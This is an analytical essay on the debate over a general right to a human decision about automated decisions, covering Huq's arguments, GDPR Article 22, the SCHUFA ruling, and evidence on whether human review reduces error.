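# The case against a general right to a human decision

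## The right to a human decision and the dispute about it

A right to a human decision entitles a person to have a human decide or review their case, with power to change the outcome, when a computer system has decided something important about them. It applies to automated decisions, which a system makes about a particular person without any human judging that person's case. For example, a bank's software may refuse a loan, or a welfare agency's may stop a benefit. European Union law has contained a version of the right since 1995, and many governments have since put something similar into statutes or ethics codes. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, has made the fullest argument against it. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq concluded that none of the usual grounds supports the right in general.

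Much of the right's appeal lies in stories like Catherine Taylor's, which Huq retells from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). Taylor, who lived in Arkansas, applied for federal housing assistance and failed an automated background check because a program that gathered data from the web had wrongly flagged her. She did not get the assistance, and the mistake came to light only when one official took the trouble to check the result.

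Huq agrees that the story is troubling, but it leaves open what the housing authority owed Taylor. Perhaps it owed her a person's attention to her file, or perhaps a background check that did not flag people wrongly. If it was the latter, better software would have served her and everyone else in her position with no official involved. Huq also gives an example that points the other way, from Flint, Michigan. In 2018 the city gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes because residents pressed for human judgement, and it then found defective pipes at a far lower rate. These decisions were about pipes, so the example bears only on accuracy and not on whether a person is owed a hearing, but it is still a reason to be wary of basing a right on one anecdote.

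### Forms of the right

*The right to human decision* (2026), a paper on law and ethics, groups proposals for the right into three main forms. Under a right to contest, the machine decides first, and a person who objects can take the result to a human reviewer. Under a right to opt out, the person can have a human decide instead of the machine. The third form bars machines from certain kinds of decision, whatever the person affected would prefer. An example would be a rule that no computer may convict a defendant.

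Requiring a human to make every decision costs far more than letting people contest a machine's decision before a human. Suppose an agency decides a million claims a year, and a proper look at a file takes twenty minutes. If a human must decide every claim, the agency needs about 333,000 hours of work, or some 200 full-time officials. If only the five per cent of claimants who object get a human reviewer, it needs ten. Expense may therefore be a good argument against a ban on machine decisions but not against a right to contest them. But a right to contest helps only people who know they can object and have the time to do it.

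The forms also share the difficulty that the line between a human and a machine decision is not sharp. People always take part at some point, because they design the system and choose how to use it, so Huq thinks the real question is when they take part. *The right to human decision* adds that decision-makers who combine human and machine judgement will blur the line further.

A general right to a human decision covers all significant automated decisions, while a limited right covers only certain domains or stakes. The United States already has something close to a limited right in the Sixth Amendment, which entitles criminal defendants to a jury. Huq remarks that if even a judge may not take the jury's place, it is hard to see how a machine could. Christine Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) defends a right to a human decision only for some high-stakes cases. An objection to the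 general right need not apply to either of these limited rights.

Reasons for wanting a human decision can be instrumental or intrinsic. Instrumental reasons concern the effects of human involvement, such as fewer errors, and Taylor's case provides one. An intrinsic reason would hold even if the human changed nothing. Someone holds an intrinsic reason, and is relying on more than accuracy, if they think the authority would have wronged Taylor by leaving the decision to a program even if the background check had been right and she did not qualify.

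The remaining distinction is between individual review and system-level oversight. In individual review, a human re-examines one person's case after the system has decided it. In system-level oversight, humans design, test, audit and correct the decision system as a whole. An auditor who examined a thousand flagged applicants might have found the fault that deprived Taylor of assistance, and corrected it for all of them, without opening Taylor's file. Opponents of the right tend to favour system-level oversight. Defenders of the right reply that a person who has received a wrong decision needs an answer about that decision.

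### What it takes to justify a right

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a person has a right when some interest of theirs is reason enough to hold others to a duty. Here the duty would fall on the agency, bank or employer that runs the system. Taxpayers and customers would bear part of the expense, and other applicants might wait longer for their own decisions. The interest in a human decision must be weighty enough to justify these burdens, which takes more than showing that a human decision would be a good idea.

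Showing that human review is sometimes useful does not establish a general right to a human decision. A second medical opinion sometimes catches a wrong diagnosis, yet few would conclude that every patient may demand one for every complaint at public expense. A defender of the general right has to identify an interest present in all significant automated decisions, show that a human decision reliably serves it, and explain why a cheaper measure would not serve it as well. Whether the cost is tolerable becomes relevant only after all three have been shown.

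Instrumental grounds are vulnerable at the second step because they depend on evidence about how humans and machines perform, which can change. If reviewers overturn more correct decisions than wrong ones, accuracy becomes an argument against the right. Intrinsic grounds avoid this problem, but they are weakest in showing that the interest is large enough. A defender has to explain what a person loses when a machine decides their case correctly, and why that loss is serious enough to impose duties on others.

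Not everyone accepts a test based on interests. Thomas Nagel and Frances Kamm have argued that some rights express a person's status and do not merely protect the person's well-being. Someone who defends the right to a human decision on grounds of dignity may adopt this view and refuse to weigh the right against its burdens in the ordinary way. But they then have to explain why a machine's decision about a parking permit or an overdraft is an affront to anyone's status, which is no easier than showing that a weighty interest is at stake.

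Legislatures often create legal rights for reasons that fall well short of this standard. Huq asks what could justify creating a right to a human decision, and sets aside whether it should take the form of a statute, a treaty or a constitutional guarantee.

### The law since 1978

Legislators adopted the right long before anyone had worked out a justification for it. A French law of 1978 barred courts from assessing a person's conduct on the basis of automatic processing that described the person's profile or personality, and a second clause extended the rule to administrative decisions. The ban applied whether or not the individual wanted a human decision. Huq found no sign that anyone had applied the law to machine learning.

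The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 recast the ban as an individual right. Article 15 required member states to give people the right not to be subject to decisions that had legal or other significant effects and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate them. States did this in different ways. Italy barred its courts from relying exclusively on automated processing, but gave people only a right to object when a private body made the decision. The right had little practical effect. Huq mentions a single German decision that touched on it, which held that credit scoring fell outside the article's scope.

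Huq also looked for the reasons behind Article 15 and found little. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave had traced the article to a worry that automation would reduce people's role in important decisions. Huq calls this a tautology because it restates the preference for human decisions without giving a reason against automated ones. He has a point, but a vague motive in 1995 does not show that no good one exists.

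The EU strengthened enforcement of the right with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which it adopted in 2016 and which took effect in May 2018. The GDPR binds companies and public bodies directly, and regulators can impose fines of millions of euros. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. It is difficult to determine how much human involvement a decision needs before it no longer counts as "solely" automated, a question on which the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the 2023 SCHUFA case on credit scores.

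The exceptions to Article 22 are broad. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where it relies on contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. The article therefore contains two of the forms, a right against fully automated decisions where no exception applies and a right to contest them where the contract or consent exception does. The first right is open to different readings. Huq calls it an opt-out, while AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban with listed exceptions.

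In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing that ban as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the plan, argued that it would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. A company could also treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a human could have taken the same decision. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that by March 2026 the changes to Article 22 appeared to have been dropped from the first compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate. The governments agreed their common position on 21 October 2026. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations between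 the two can begin only after that. As of December 2026, Article 22 still has its original wording.

The United Kingdom has already made a change of this kind, moving from a qualified ban to a right to contest for most automated decisions. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with rules that generally allow organisations to fully automate significant decisions. They must inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

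The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead works mostly at the level of the system. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use, and for some uses of remote biometric identification, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 86 gives a person affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation. Neither article gives that person a right to a human decision. In June 2026, Parliament and Council approved amendments to the Act based on a Commission proposal that included a delay to the high-risk duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presents the changes as making compliance easier for companies while keeping the law's main provisions.

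The United States has no equivalent of Article 22. The closest case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis challenged his sentence because the trial court had received a risk score from a commercial tool called COMPAS. He objected that he could not properly examine how the tool worked, and that it drew on data about groups of offenders rather than about him in particular. The state supreme court rejected his challenge, reasoning that the tool used only public data and answers he had supplied, so he had been able to deny or explain the information behind the score. But it also held that a score may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can safely remain in the community.

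Huq takes this to require a human judge and so to rule out full automation. Even so, *Loomis* gives only modest support to a right to a human decision, because it restricts the weight a judge may put on a score in a setting where liberty is at stake and a judge is already hearing the case. Neither is true of a refused loan or a failed job application. American due process law might offer a wider basis, since it promises notice and some kind of hearing, and a hearing arguably requires a person to listen or read. When Huq wrote, no litigant had squarely made that argument in court.

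Formal support for the right has spread quickly elsewhere. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the United Arab Emirates, Uruguay, the EU and the United States among the right's supporters, and notes that the governments endorsing it have jurisdiction over most of the world's population. Many of these endorsements are in non-binding ethics guidelines, but others are law. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets people reject a decision that significantly affects them if automated processing alone produced it. An African Union convention with a similar right came into force among fifteen states in June 2023.

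Yuval Shany, an international lawyer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, sees a new human right emerging from this record. His *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023) argues that new human rights tend to win recognition in a regular pattern. Their advocates make moral claims, then show that the right would address an existing problem without imposing unacceptable burdens, and finally point to broad political support. Shany thinks the right to a human decision largely fits this pattern. Lawmakers have cited arbitrary power, discrimination, weak accountability and the exclusion of people from decisions about themselves. They have also cited the indignity of being judged by a process that lacks empathy and considers a "data shadow" instead of the person. The right's advocates have tended not to cite political support, but Shany expects this to change as more countries adopt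 the right.

This is good evidence about where international law is heading. It is a weak reply to Huq, though Shany does not really offer it as one. In a longer article, *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision* (2023), he calls his criteria mostly descriptive. They record how advocates have justified new rights in the past and do not settle how anyone ought to justify them. Agreement among thirty governments does not make an argument sound. Shany also concedes that the right is hard to derive from existing ones such as privacy or due process and would have to be a new human right, which makes the need to justify it more pressing.

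### What the opponents deny

Defenders of the right give six main arguments. First, a human reviewer will catch errors like those that hurt Catherine Taylor. Second, people are entitled to be heard by someone who can answer them with reasons, a claim related to the right to explanation that the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends. Third, everyone is entitled to be judged as an individual, but a machine treats a person as a member of a statistical group. Fourth, letting a device decide a person's fate fails to respect their dignity as a person. Fifth, some decisions call for moral judgement, including mercy, and defenders doubt that a machine can exercise it. Sixth, in a democracy, an identifiable human should answer for each exercise of power over a citizen.

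Huq argues that none of the arguments he examines securely supports a general right. Opponents of the right hold that people do not gain a claim to have a human make or review a decision merely because an automated decision affects them significantly. A single sound argument of sufficient scope would refute this position. A defender might also try to combine arguments, using accuracy to support the right in some domains and dignity in others, until every domain is covered. Opponents can answer that this would produce a collection of limited rights, each with its own conditions, and that calling the collection general adds nothing.

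The thesis is compatible with limiting and supervising machine decisions, and Huq himself accepts considerable limits. He confines machine decisions to high-volume matters with enough historical data to support good predictions. These include welfare claims, hiring and the predictive side of bail and sentencing, but exclude much of what courts now settle at trial. He would not use a machine where nothing measurable reflects the quality being judged. For instance, an employer with no good measure of job performance should drop automated evaluation of its staff. He thinks many of the tools that governments now use are badly flawed, and as a remedy he proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", with built-in protections for due process, privacy and equality. His argument covers only state action, partly because the state's decisions can take away liberty or basic income, and so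 present the strongest case for a human decision.

Huq concedes that machines should not make decisions that involve ethical or otherwise morally charged judgements. Yet he counts bail and sentencing predictions among the proper uses of machines, and many people would call any decision to lock someone up morally charged. He can reply that the machine only forecasts and a judge makes the moral judgement. That reply works only if the forecast can be cleanly separated from the moral judgement and the judge does more than adopt the forecast. Otherwise, his exception may give defenders of the right a good part of what his thesis denies them.

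## Which human act the right requires

A judge who adopts a risk forecast without much thought has signed the decision but may not have made it. The same doubt arises wherever people and software share the work. Until someone settles it, nobody can say when an agency has respected a right to a human decision. Huq uses this difficulty to argue that the right is narrower than its name suggests and harder to justify.

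### The argument from timing

Suppose a bank's software estimates that an applicant has a 12 per cent chance of defaulting on a loan. The bank's cut-off is 10 per cent, so it emails a refusal without any employee looking at the application. But people made almost all the decisions that led to the refusal. They defined "default" as falling ninety days behind within two years, and they chose which past customers' records the system learned from and which facts about those customers it could use.

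The cut-off also reflects a view about which mistakes are worse. If the bank earns €1,000 when a customer repays and loses €9,000 when one defaults, it breaks even at a 10 per cent risk of default, where nine customers repay for each one who does not. That cut-off suits a bank that cares only about profit, but it excludes applicants with a 12 per cent risk, 88 per cent of whom would have repaid. A lender more concerned about these wrongful denials would set the cut-off higher and give this applicant her loan.

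Huq's own list of human choices concentrates on the engineering. Designers have to judge which kind of model suits the data, because each kind finds some patterns more readily than others. They also clean and label the data and adjust the model when its results are poor. The data record earlier human conduct, so arrest records, for instance, may reflect the assumptions of the officers who made the arrests. Once the system is running, people have to maintain it. Huq therefore doubts that any decision is literally "based solely on automated processing", the phrase in Article 22 of the GDPR.

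If any human contribution satisfies the right, then every machine decision satisfies it, including the emailed refusal, and the right forbids nothing. To forbid anything, it must require human judgement after the system has classified a particular person. But people take part both in the procedures that the right allows and in those it forbids, so its defenders have to explain why taking part later matters so much. Without an explanation, Huq warns, the right may amount to little more than an aesthetic preference.

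Huq tied the first step to the technology of 2020, when even software that built other software needed an engineer to guide it. Progress in automating that guidance weakens the step a little, but the argument still holds. A bank that let software design its whole scoring system would still have chosen to use the software and told it what to aim for. Anyone who thinks this is too little to count as human judgement of the applicant already accepts that the right concerns something more specific than human involvement.

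Timing is not enough either. The applicant might get the same refusal in three other ways. In the second version, a clerk signs the letter without reading the file. In the third, a loan officer opens the file, sees the score and refuses, as he nearly always does when the score is too low. In the fourth, the officer sets the score aside, reviews her income, debts and explanation of an old missed payment, and concludes that the bank should not lend.

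If the right required only that a human act at the right time, a bank could comply by hiring clerks to sign letters, and the applicant would gain nothing. Defenders therefore have to say what the human reviewer must do, and Huq points out that the GDPR does not settle this. Review could mean reconsidering the decision on its merits, or only checking that the procedure and the software worked properly. An official who checked that the software had matched the right person's records would have kept Catherine Taylor from being wrongly flagged, but would not have judged her application. The choice also determines how much time the right requires, because a signature takes seconds and a full reconsideration means reading the file carefully. Defenders cannot claim that the same right takes as little time as a signature and brings the benefits of a full reconsideration.

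### The score as the decision

The third version is the hardest to classify, and something close to it reached the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores consumers' creditworthiness. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, would not say which factors it counted or how heavily. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to step in, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, and the judges there asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

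In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability, and nobody disputed that the credit agency SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. To show that the score affected people seriously enough for the article to apply, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is poor. Where a score plays such a determining role, the agency makes the decision by producing it, and needs one of the article's exceptions to do so lawfully.

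The Court wanted to close the gap that would open if the score counted only as preparation. SCHUFA would then escape Article 22 because it had refused nobody, and it would not owe OQ the information about the score's logic that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The bank might owe her that information but could not supply it, since lenders generally do not have it. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle rather than an opt-out, so an organisation can breach it even if the person affected never objects.

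Defenders of the right can take some encouragement from this, because putting a bank between the score and the applicant did not take the score outside Article 22. But the Court reached its result by treating the score itself as the decision. It did not examine what anyone at the bank had done, or say what a loan officer would have to do for the refusal to be his own. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, it is far from clear that a score is a decision, and the Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' description of how lenders behave. Oddly, the same score may therefore be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to a bank that almost always follows its scores, but only information when SCHUFA sends it to a bank that departs from them a third of the time.

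The Court also did not explain why a human should intervene after the score is produced. It described Article 22 as protection against the particular risks of automated processing, and the risks it drew from the GDPR's preamble were mainly error and discrimination. These are instrumental reasons for protection. Besides the right to human intervention, the Court listed safeguards such as sound statistical methods and the correction of inaccurate data, which are forms of system-level oversight that Huq would welcome.

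### Signatures and meaningful involvement

Rules that apply only to fully automated decisions give organisations a motive to add a person who changes nothing. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for an otherwise automatic process in which a human serves as a rubber stamp. In one of his examples, a border officer receives a list of passengers selected by an algorithm from airline records. Officially the officer decides whom to search. But an EU border guard has on average about twelve seconds to assess a traveller, and people familiar with the practice told Wagner that an officer would be very unlikely to ignore a lead from the system. Police forces also use the searches to test the algorithm, which gives officers a further reason to search everyone on the list. Wagner's evidence about how officers respond to the list is thin, since it comes largely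 from those conversations, but the arrangement is familiar from other work, such as that of a clerk who signs letters without reading them.

Wagner lists seven signs that distinguish quasi-automation from real human control. Quasi-automation is more likely when the person has little time, few qualifications or little support for the task, or has to adapt to a system that should have been designed around them. Heavy personal liability is also a warning sign, because the organisation may want the person there more to take the blame than to decide. For real control, the person also needs all the relevant information and the authority to change the outcome, and must use that authority regularly.

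The last of these signs is a poor guide on its own. Suppose the software refuses a thousand applicants and ten of the refusals are wrong. An officer who studies every file and catches every mistake will disagree with the software one per cent of the time, which looks much like rubber-stamping. An officer who reverses ten refusals at random has the same record. What matters is whether the officer would have changed the outcome if the file had justified it, and a bank could test this by adding files with known errors to the queue. There is evidence that many reviewers defer to software even when it is wrong, so a bank should not assume that its staff would pass such a test.

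Official guidance sets much the same requirements as Wagner. He quotes the Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU data protection regulators that interpreted the GDPR before it took effect, which wanted oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the available input and output data. The clerk fails this test and the officer in the fourth version passes it. The officer in the third version has the authority, but he is only expected to consider the data available to him. If SCHUFA keeps its weightings secret, he can consider everything he has and still be unable to tell whether the score is any good.

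On the day of the SCHUFA ruling, the Hamburg regulator took a stricter line, saying that a computer-generated suggestion could itself count as a decision if it plays a significant role in what follows, according to the legal news service DataGuidance. Many tools that organisations describe as decision support would then fall under Article 22. Dutch courts had already faced similar questions. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, describes a case in The Hague about SyRI, a government system that flagged people for investigation for welfare fraud. In 2020 the court held that a flag significantly affected the person, but it left open whether Article 22 applied, because it could rule against the system on privacy grounds. In April 2023 the Amsterdam appeal court did apply the concept of an automated decision to processes on the ride-hailing platforms Uber and Ola, including rating drivers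 and deactivating the accounts of those suspected of fraud.

### Where the human enters the computation

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives a more exact way to sort these arrangements. It borrows the oracle machine from the theory of computation, a program that can pause, query an outside source and continue with the answer. In the paper's model the outside source is a human, and the paper looks at how many of the program's questions are "real queries", meaning that different answers can lead to different results.

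In trivial monitoring, the program asks no real queries, and the human can stop it but cannot otherwise affect its output. In endpoint action, the program asks one real query at the end, and the human's answer is the result. In involved interaction, the program asks more than one real query, with no limit fixed in advance, and continues computing with each answer. Using a route planner is trivial monitoring if the driver can only accept or reject a single route, endpoint action if the driver picks from several, and involved interaction if the driver and software work out the timing, stops and roads together.

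The formal version shows that a late human decision is limited by what the software passes on. Let *x* be everything in the application, *g*(*x*) what the software passes on to the officer, and *f* the officer's way of deciding. Endpoint action then produces the result *f*(*g*(*x*)). If *g*(*x*) is only a score, the officer cannot tell apart two applicants with the same score, so he cannot treat them differently for any reason to do with them, however conscientious he is. To judge the applicant herself, he needs *g*(*x*) to include the facts about her that might matter. The third and fourth versions of the refusal differ at least as much in whether the officer receives those facts as in how much effort he makes.

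Chiodo and colleagues conclude that EU and British law generally treats trivial monitoring as full automation and accepts endpoint action as human involvement. They cite guidance in which the British regulator expects a person to weigh up and interpret an output before applying it to anyone. They also argue that endpoint action can slip back into trivial monitoring, and they read SCHUFA as an example in which banks simply accepted applicants above a certain score and rejected the rest. This reading goes further than the ruling, in which the CJEU accepted that poor scores nearly always led to refusals but made no finding about how bank staff used them and did not discuss kinds of human oversight.

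The idea of slipping back also applies too widely. Code could replace an officer who approves every score above a threshold, but it could also replace an official who carefully applies a clear published rule to the facts in a file. If people whom code could replace have not decided, then many junior officials have never decided anything, and the right would condemn a good deal of ordinary human administration. The taxonomy helps find the points where a person could change the result, but it cannot establish that anyone is owed a person at those points.

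Chiodo and colleagues want the law to encourage involved interaction, partly because each question the program asks reveals something about what it is doing. But they admit that the more often human and machine exchange answers, the harder it becomes to say whose contribution produced the result. This is a problem for anyone who wants the right so that an identifiable person answers for the decision, because that person may be hardest to find in the arrangement with the most human involvement.

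### Deciding about a population and about a person

Critics of Huq can reply that the designers of the scoring system and the officer who reconsiders the file make different kinds of decision. The designers made a judgement about a population, that the bank is better off not lending to people with an estimated risk above 10 per cent, and they didn't need to know that this applicant existed. Refusing her takes a further judgement, that the policy fits her case and that nothing about her calls for an exception. When the refusal is automatic, nobody makes that judgement, so nobody can answer for applying the rule to her. Huq recognises the feeling behind this reply, that knowing an engineer once calibrated the machine is little comfort.

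An Italian court took a similar position in 2019. The education ministry had used software to assign teachers to schools, and thousands were sent to the wrong posts. Biber reports that the Administrative Court of Lazio held that software could never fully replace an inquiry by a human official, even if it were perfect, and could play only an auxiliary role. This is a bold claim, and an intrinsic one, because it applies even to perfect software. But the court supported it mainly by appealing to the Italian constitution and the right to a fair trial, and did not explain how that right applied. The case was also an odd one for such a claim, since better software could have corrected the placements. Five months earlier, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, had responded to the same problem by requiring that citizens and judges be able to understand the rule the software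 followed. An agency can meet that requirement without having an official look at each case.

Opponents have a good answer to the claim that every application of a rule needs its own human judgement. Suppose a state pays pensions from the age of 67 and a man of 66 applies. The legislators had never heard of him, so the rule still has to be applied to his case, but an official who refuses him only reads his date of birth and has nothing to judge. It would be strange to say that the state wronged him because a computer read the date instead.

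Opponents can also distinguish making a decision from answering for it. Once the applicant complained, the bank's head of lending could explain, defend or reverse the automatic refusal without having had any part in it. If the applicant is owed only someone who will answer for the refusal, a right to contest it would be enough, and the bank could keep emailing automatic refusals.

The critics' reply still meets part of Huq's challenge, because it gives a more than aesthetic reason to prefer human judgement at the later moment. That is when someone can first compare the rule with the actual person and notice something the designers left out, such as that the applicant missed her payment during a month in hospital. But this advantage exists only where facts outside the system's inputs could properly change the outcome, and where the reviewer has the information, time and authority to act on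 them. The pension case fails the first condition and the clerk fails the second, so the reply does not support a general right.

The reason is also instrumental, since the officer's look at the file is valuable for what it might turn up. Some defenders believe that the bank wrongs the applicant even if a full reconsideration would have confirmed the refusal. The distinction between a population and a person helps them less. It identifies the judgement that nobody made about her, but saying that somebody must make it, whatever the result, repeats the demand that Huq asked them to justify. They need a separate reason, such as Susienka's claim that a person has to bear the moral weight of some grave decisions.

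## Whether human review reduces error

Huq's main reply to the argument from accuracy is that its supporters count the mistakes reviewers correct but not the ones reviewers introduce. A loan officer who reopens a refused application may correct a mistake or may approve someone who will not repay.

The argument for a right to human review is that software makes mistakes and people can recognise many of them, so someone with this right is less likely to be left with a wrong decision. Events in Michigan seem to support this. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes MIDAS, a system that the state's unemployment agency used to detect benefit fraud. It flagged people and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked. If nobody answered, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any official looking at the case. An audit later found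 that 93 per cent of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those that an official had reviewed. The state reversed about 44,000 cases and, after a class action, agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

The officials may have received different kinds of cases from those that MIDAS handled alone, so their review may not explain the whole gap. An error rate of 44 per cent is still dreadful for accusations of fraud. Review spared some people false accusations, but an agency with software this bad should stop using it.

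### Undue process

Huq judges a system's accuracy across everyone it decides about. He notes that American courts treat a procedure as accurate enough if it keeps the overall risk of error acceptable, and that they do not promise each person a correct result. Proof beyond reasonable doubt still allows some wrongful convictions, and the Supreme Court has left open whether an innocent prisoner has a federal right to relief on that ground alone. Huq concludes that the error in Catherine Taylor's case does not by itself show that anyone wronged her. That depends on whether a flawed system classified her and whether adding an official would have reduced total errors.

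An agency that accepts a two per cent error rate does not know in advance whom the errors will hurt. Once Taylor proves that the program has flagged her wrongly, the agency does know, and refusing to correct a known mistake is harder to defend than tolerating unknown ones. Huq can answer that the official hears from many people who say what Taylor said, some of whom are mistaken or lying, so the official does not know of any mistake until they have worked out whom to believe.

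Huq calls review that does more harm than good "undue process", a term he takes from the legal scholar Adam Samaha, who argued that the constitution may set a maximum as well as a minimum amount of procedure. Huq uses the idea to show how perverse it would be to insist on a step that makes decisions worse, not to suggest that anyone could sue over too much review. Judge Henry Friendly had already pointed out that every extra safeguard uses up limited resources, so at some point its cost exceeds its benefit. Huq's worry would remain even if review were free, because a reviewer who overturns more correct decisions than wrong ones harms the population the right is supposed to protect.

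An obvious fix is to review only refusals. People who received the benefit have no complaint, and the worst a reviewer can do is leave a refusal in place. Huq also considers a narrower version, in which only applicants who just missed the cut-off may appeal.

Huq doubts that either version escapes the problem, partly because money, education and social class affect who contests a decision but have little to do with whether it was wrong. He imagines Elizabeth, an undeserving counterpart to Catherine Taylor. She appeals too, perhaps with false information, and the official has no easy way to tell the two apart. Economists call this a pooling equilibrium. Deserving and undeserving applicants behave alike, so the official learns little about whether someone is deserving from the fact that they appealed.

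Elizabeth's success may also harm other people. Welfare granted wrongly may use money that would have gone to someone in need, and someone wrongly released on bail may commit a violent crime. Huq thinks much of the right's appeal depends on ignoring these harms.

Human review only has to correct enough wrongful denials to outweigh the wrongful grants it produces. Huq asks too much when he objects that it would have to correct wrongful denials and nothing else. He thinks review is unlikely to reduce errors overall, but he does not work through any numbers.

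### A worked example

Suppose a welfare agency's system refuses 2,300 people in a month, 400 of whom qualify for the benefit. Anyone refused may ask an official to review the decision, and 160 of the eligible applicants and 570 of the ineligible ones do. The official reverses 80 per cent of the wrongful denials she reviews and 20 per cent of the rightful ones. She corrects 128 errors and makes 114 new ones, so the number of errors falls from 400 to 386.

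That is a small improvement for reading 730 files, and it disappears if the official is slightly more credulous. If she reverses 30 per cent of the rightful denials, she makes 171 new errors while still correcting 128, and the total number of errors rises to 443. The table shows these results with two other variations.

| Reviewer and appeals | Wrongful denials corrected | Wrongful grants made | Change in total errors |
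|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses 80% of wrongful and 10% of rightful denials | 128 | 57 | 71 fewer |
| Reverses 80% and 20% | 128 | 114 | 14 fewer |
| Reverses 80% and 30% | 128 | 171 | 43 more |
| Reverses 80% and 20%, but only 100 eligible people appeal | 80 | 114 | 34 more |

A reviewer who is right about four appeals in five achieves so little because ineligible appellants outnumber eligible ones by more than three to one, so even a low rate of mistakes about the ineligible produces many errors. Better software makes this imbalance worse. If the agency improved its system so that it wrongly denied only 200 people, and 80 of them appealed, the same official would correct 64 errors and still introduce 114 new ones. Review that was worth having when the system was poor can therefore become harmful as the system improves, even if the reviewers are just as skilled.

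The agency might not notice whether review has reduced errors. In the version where total errors fall by 14, 242 of the 730 appeals succeed, or about a third, but 114 of the successful appellants did not qualify. A high success rate shows only that reviewers often disagree with the system, though a journalist could reasonably take it as evidence that the software is terrible.

So far the example treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which few people would accept. A wrongful denial may leave a family unable to pay the rent, while a wrongful grant costs the agency some money. Let *w* be the number of wrongful grants that are together as bad as one wrongful denial. Review is then worthwhile, leaving aside the cost of the official's time, when

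*w* × (wrongful denials corrected) > (wrongful grants made).

For the official who corrects 128 errors and makes 171, *w* has to be more than about 1.3. Someone who thinks a wrongful denial of welfare is five times as bad as a wrongful grant would approve of every version in the table. Counting errors cannot determine what *w* should be, and the same person might weigh the errors quite differently for bail, where a wrongful grant could release someone who goes on to commit a serious assault.

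Opponents can reply that an agency with such a high *w* should first loosen its cut-off, which would also help some of the 240 eligible people in the example who never appealed. A defender of review who cares mostly about wrongful denials should want that change too. But a looser cut-off still admits people according to their scores, while a reviewer can respond to facts that the scores leave out. Which does more good depends on the reviewer's skill, and there is a good deal of evidence about that.

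### Early evidence on overrides

The American psychologist Paul Meehl predicted in 1954 that mechanical methods of forecasting would outperform the judgement of trained clinicians. The standard exception is the broken-leg case, in which a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but he broke his leg this morning. Anyone who knows about the injury should ignore the prediction. People are justified in overriding a formula when they know a similarly important fact that it leaves out, but they often think they know such a fact when they don't.

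Huq cites several studies of professionals who could override offenders' statistical risk scores. In two of them, published in 2016 and 2018, probation officers' overrides made predictions of reoffending less accurate. A 2005 meta-analysis of research on sex offenders also found that unadjusted statistical predictions were the most accurate. These findings count against review, but a sound override can look like a mistake in the records. If an officer raises someone's risk level, that person may be supervised more closely and not reoffend as a result.

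Huq's most prominent example is *United States v. Booker*, the 2005 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that the federal sentencing guidelines were no longer binding. He regards the guidelines as a very simple algorithm, and *Booker* as the addition of human review. The economist and lawyer Crystal Yang found that differences between judges' sentences then doubled, and that a defendant who happened to get a harsh judge could receive a sentence six months longer. Some studies also found wider racial disparities. Huq suspects that the judges' discretion did more harm than good.

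*Booker* is weaker evidence than this suggests. Wider differences between the sentences judges give similar offenders do suggest error, since at least one judge is presumably wrong. But a binding rule can be wrong for everybody in the same way, and departing from it might then reduce error while increasing disparity. Huq concedes in a footnote that disparity alone does not show that an arrangement is flawed, because whether a difference is unwarranted depends on why we punish. Nobody can calculate the net error rate of sentencing without first settling why we punish.

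Research on government use of algorithms has reached conclusions similar to Huq's. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen require human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. At least twelve entitle people to human intervention after an automated decision. The documents rarely cite evidence that human oversight works, and Green found that most of the research suggests it does not. People struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's output, so they reject good advice and accept bad advice. For instance, judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates.

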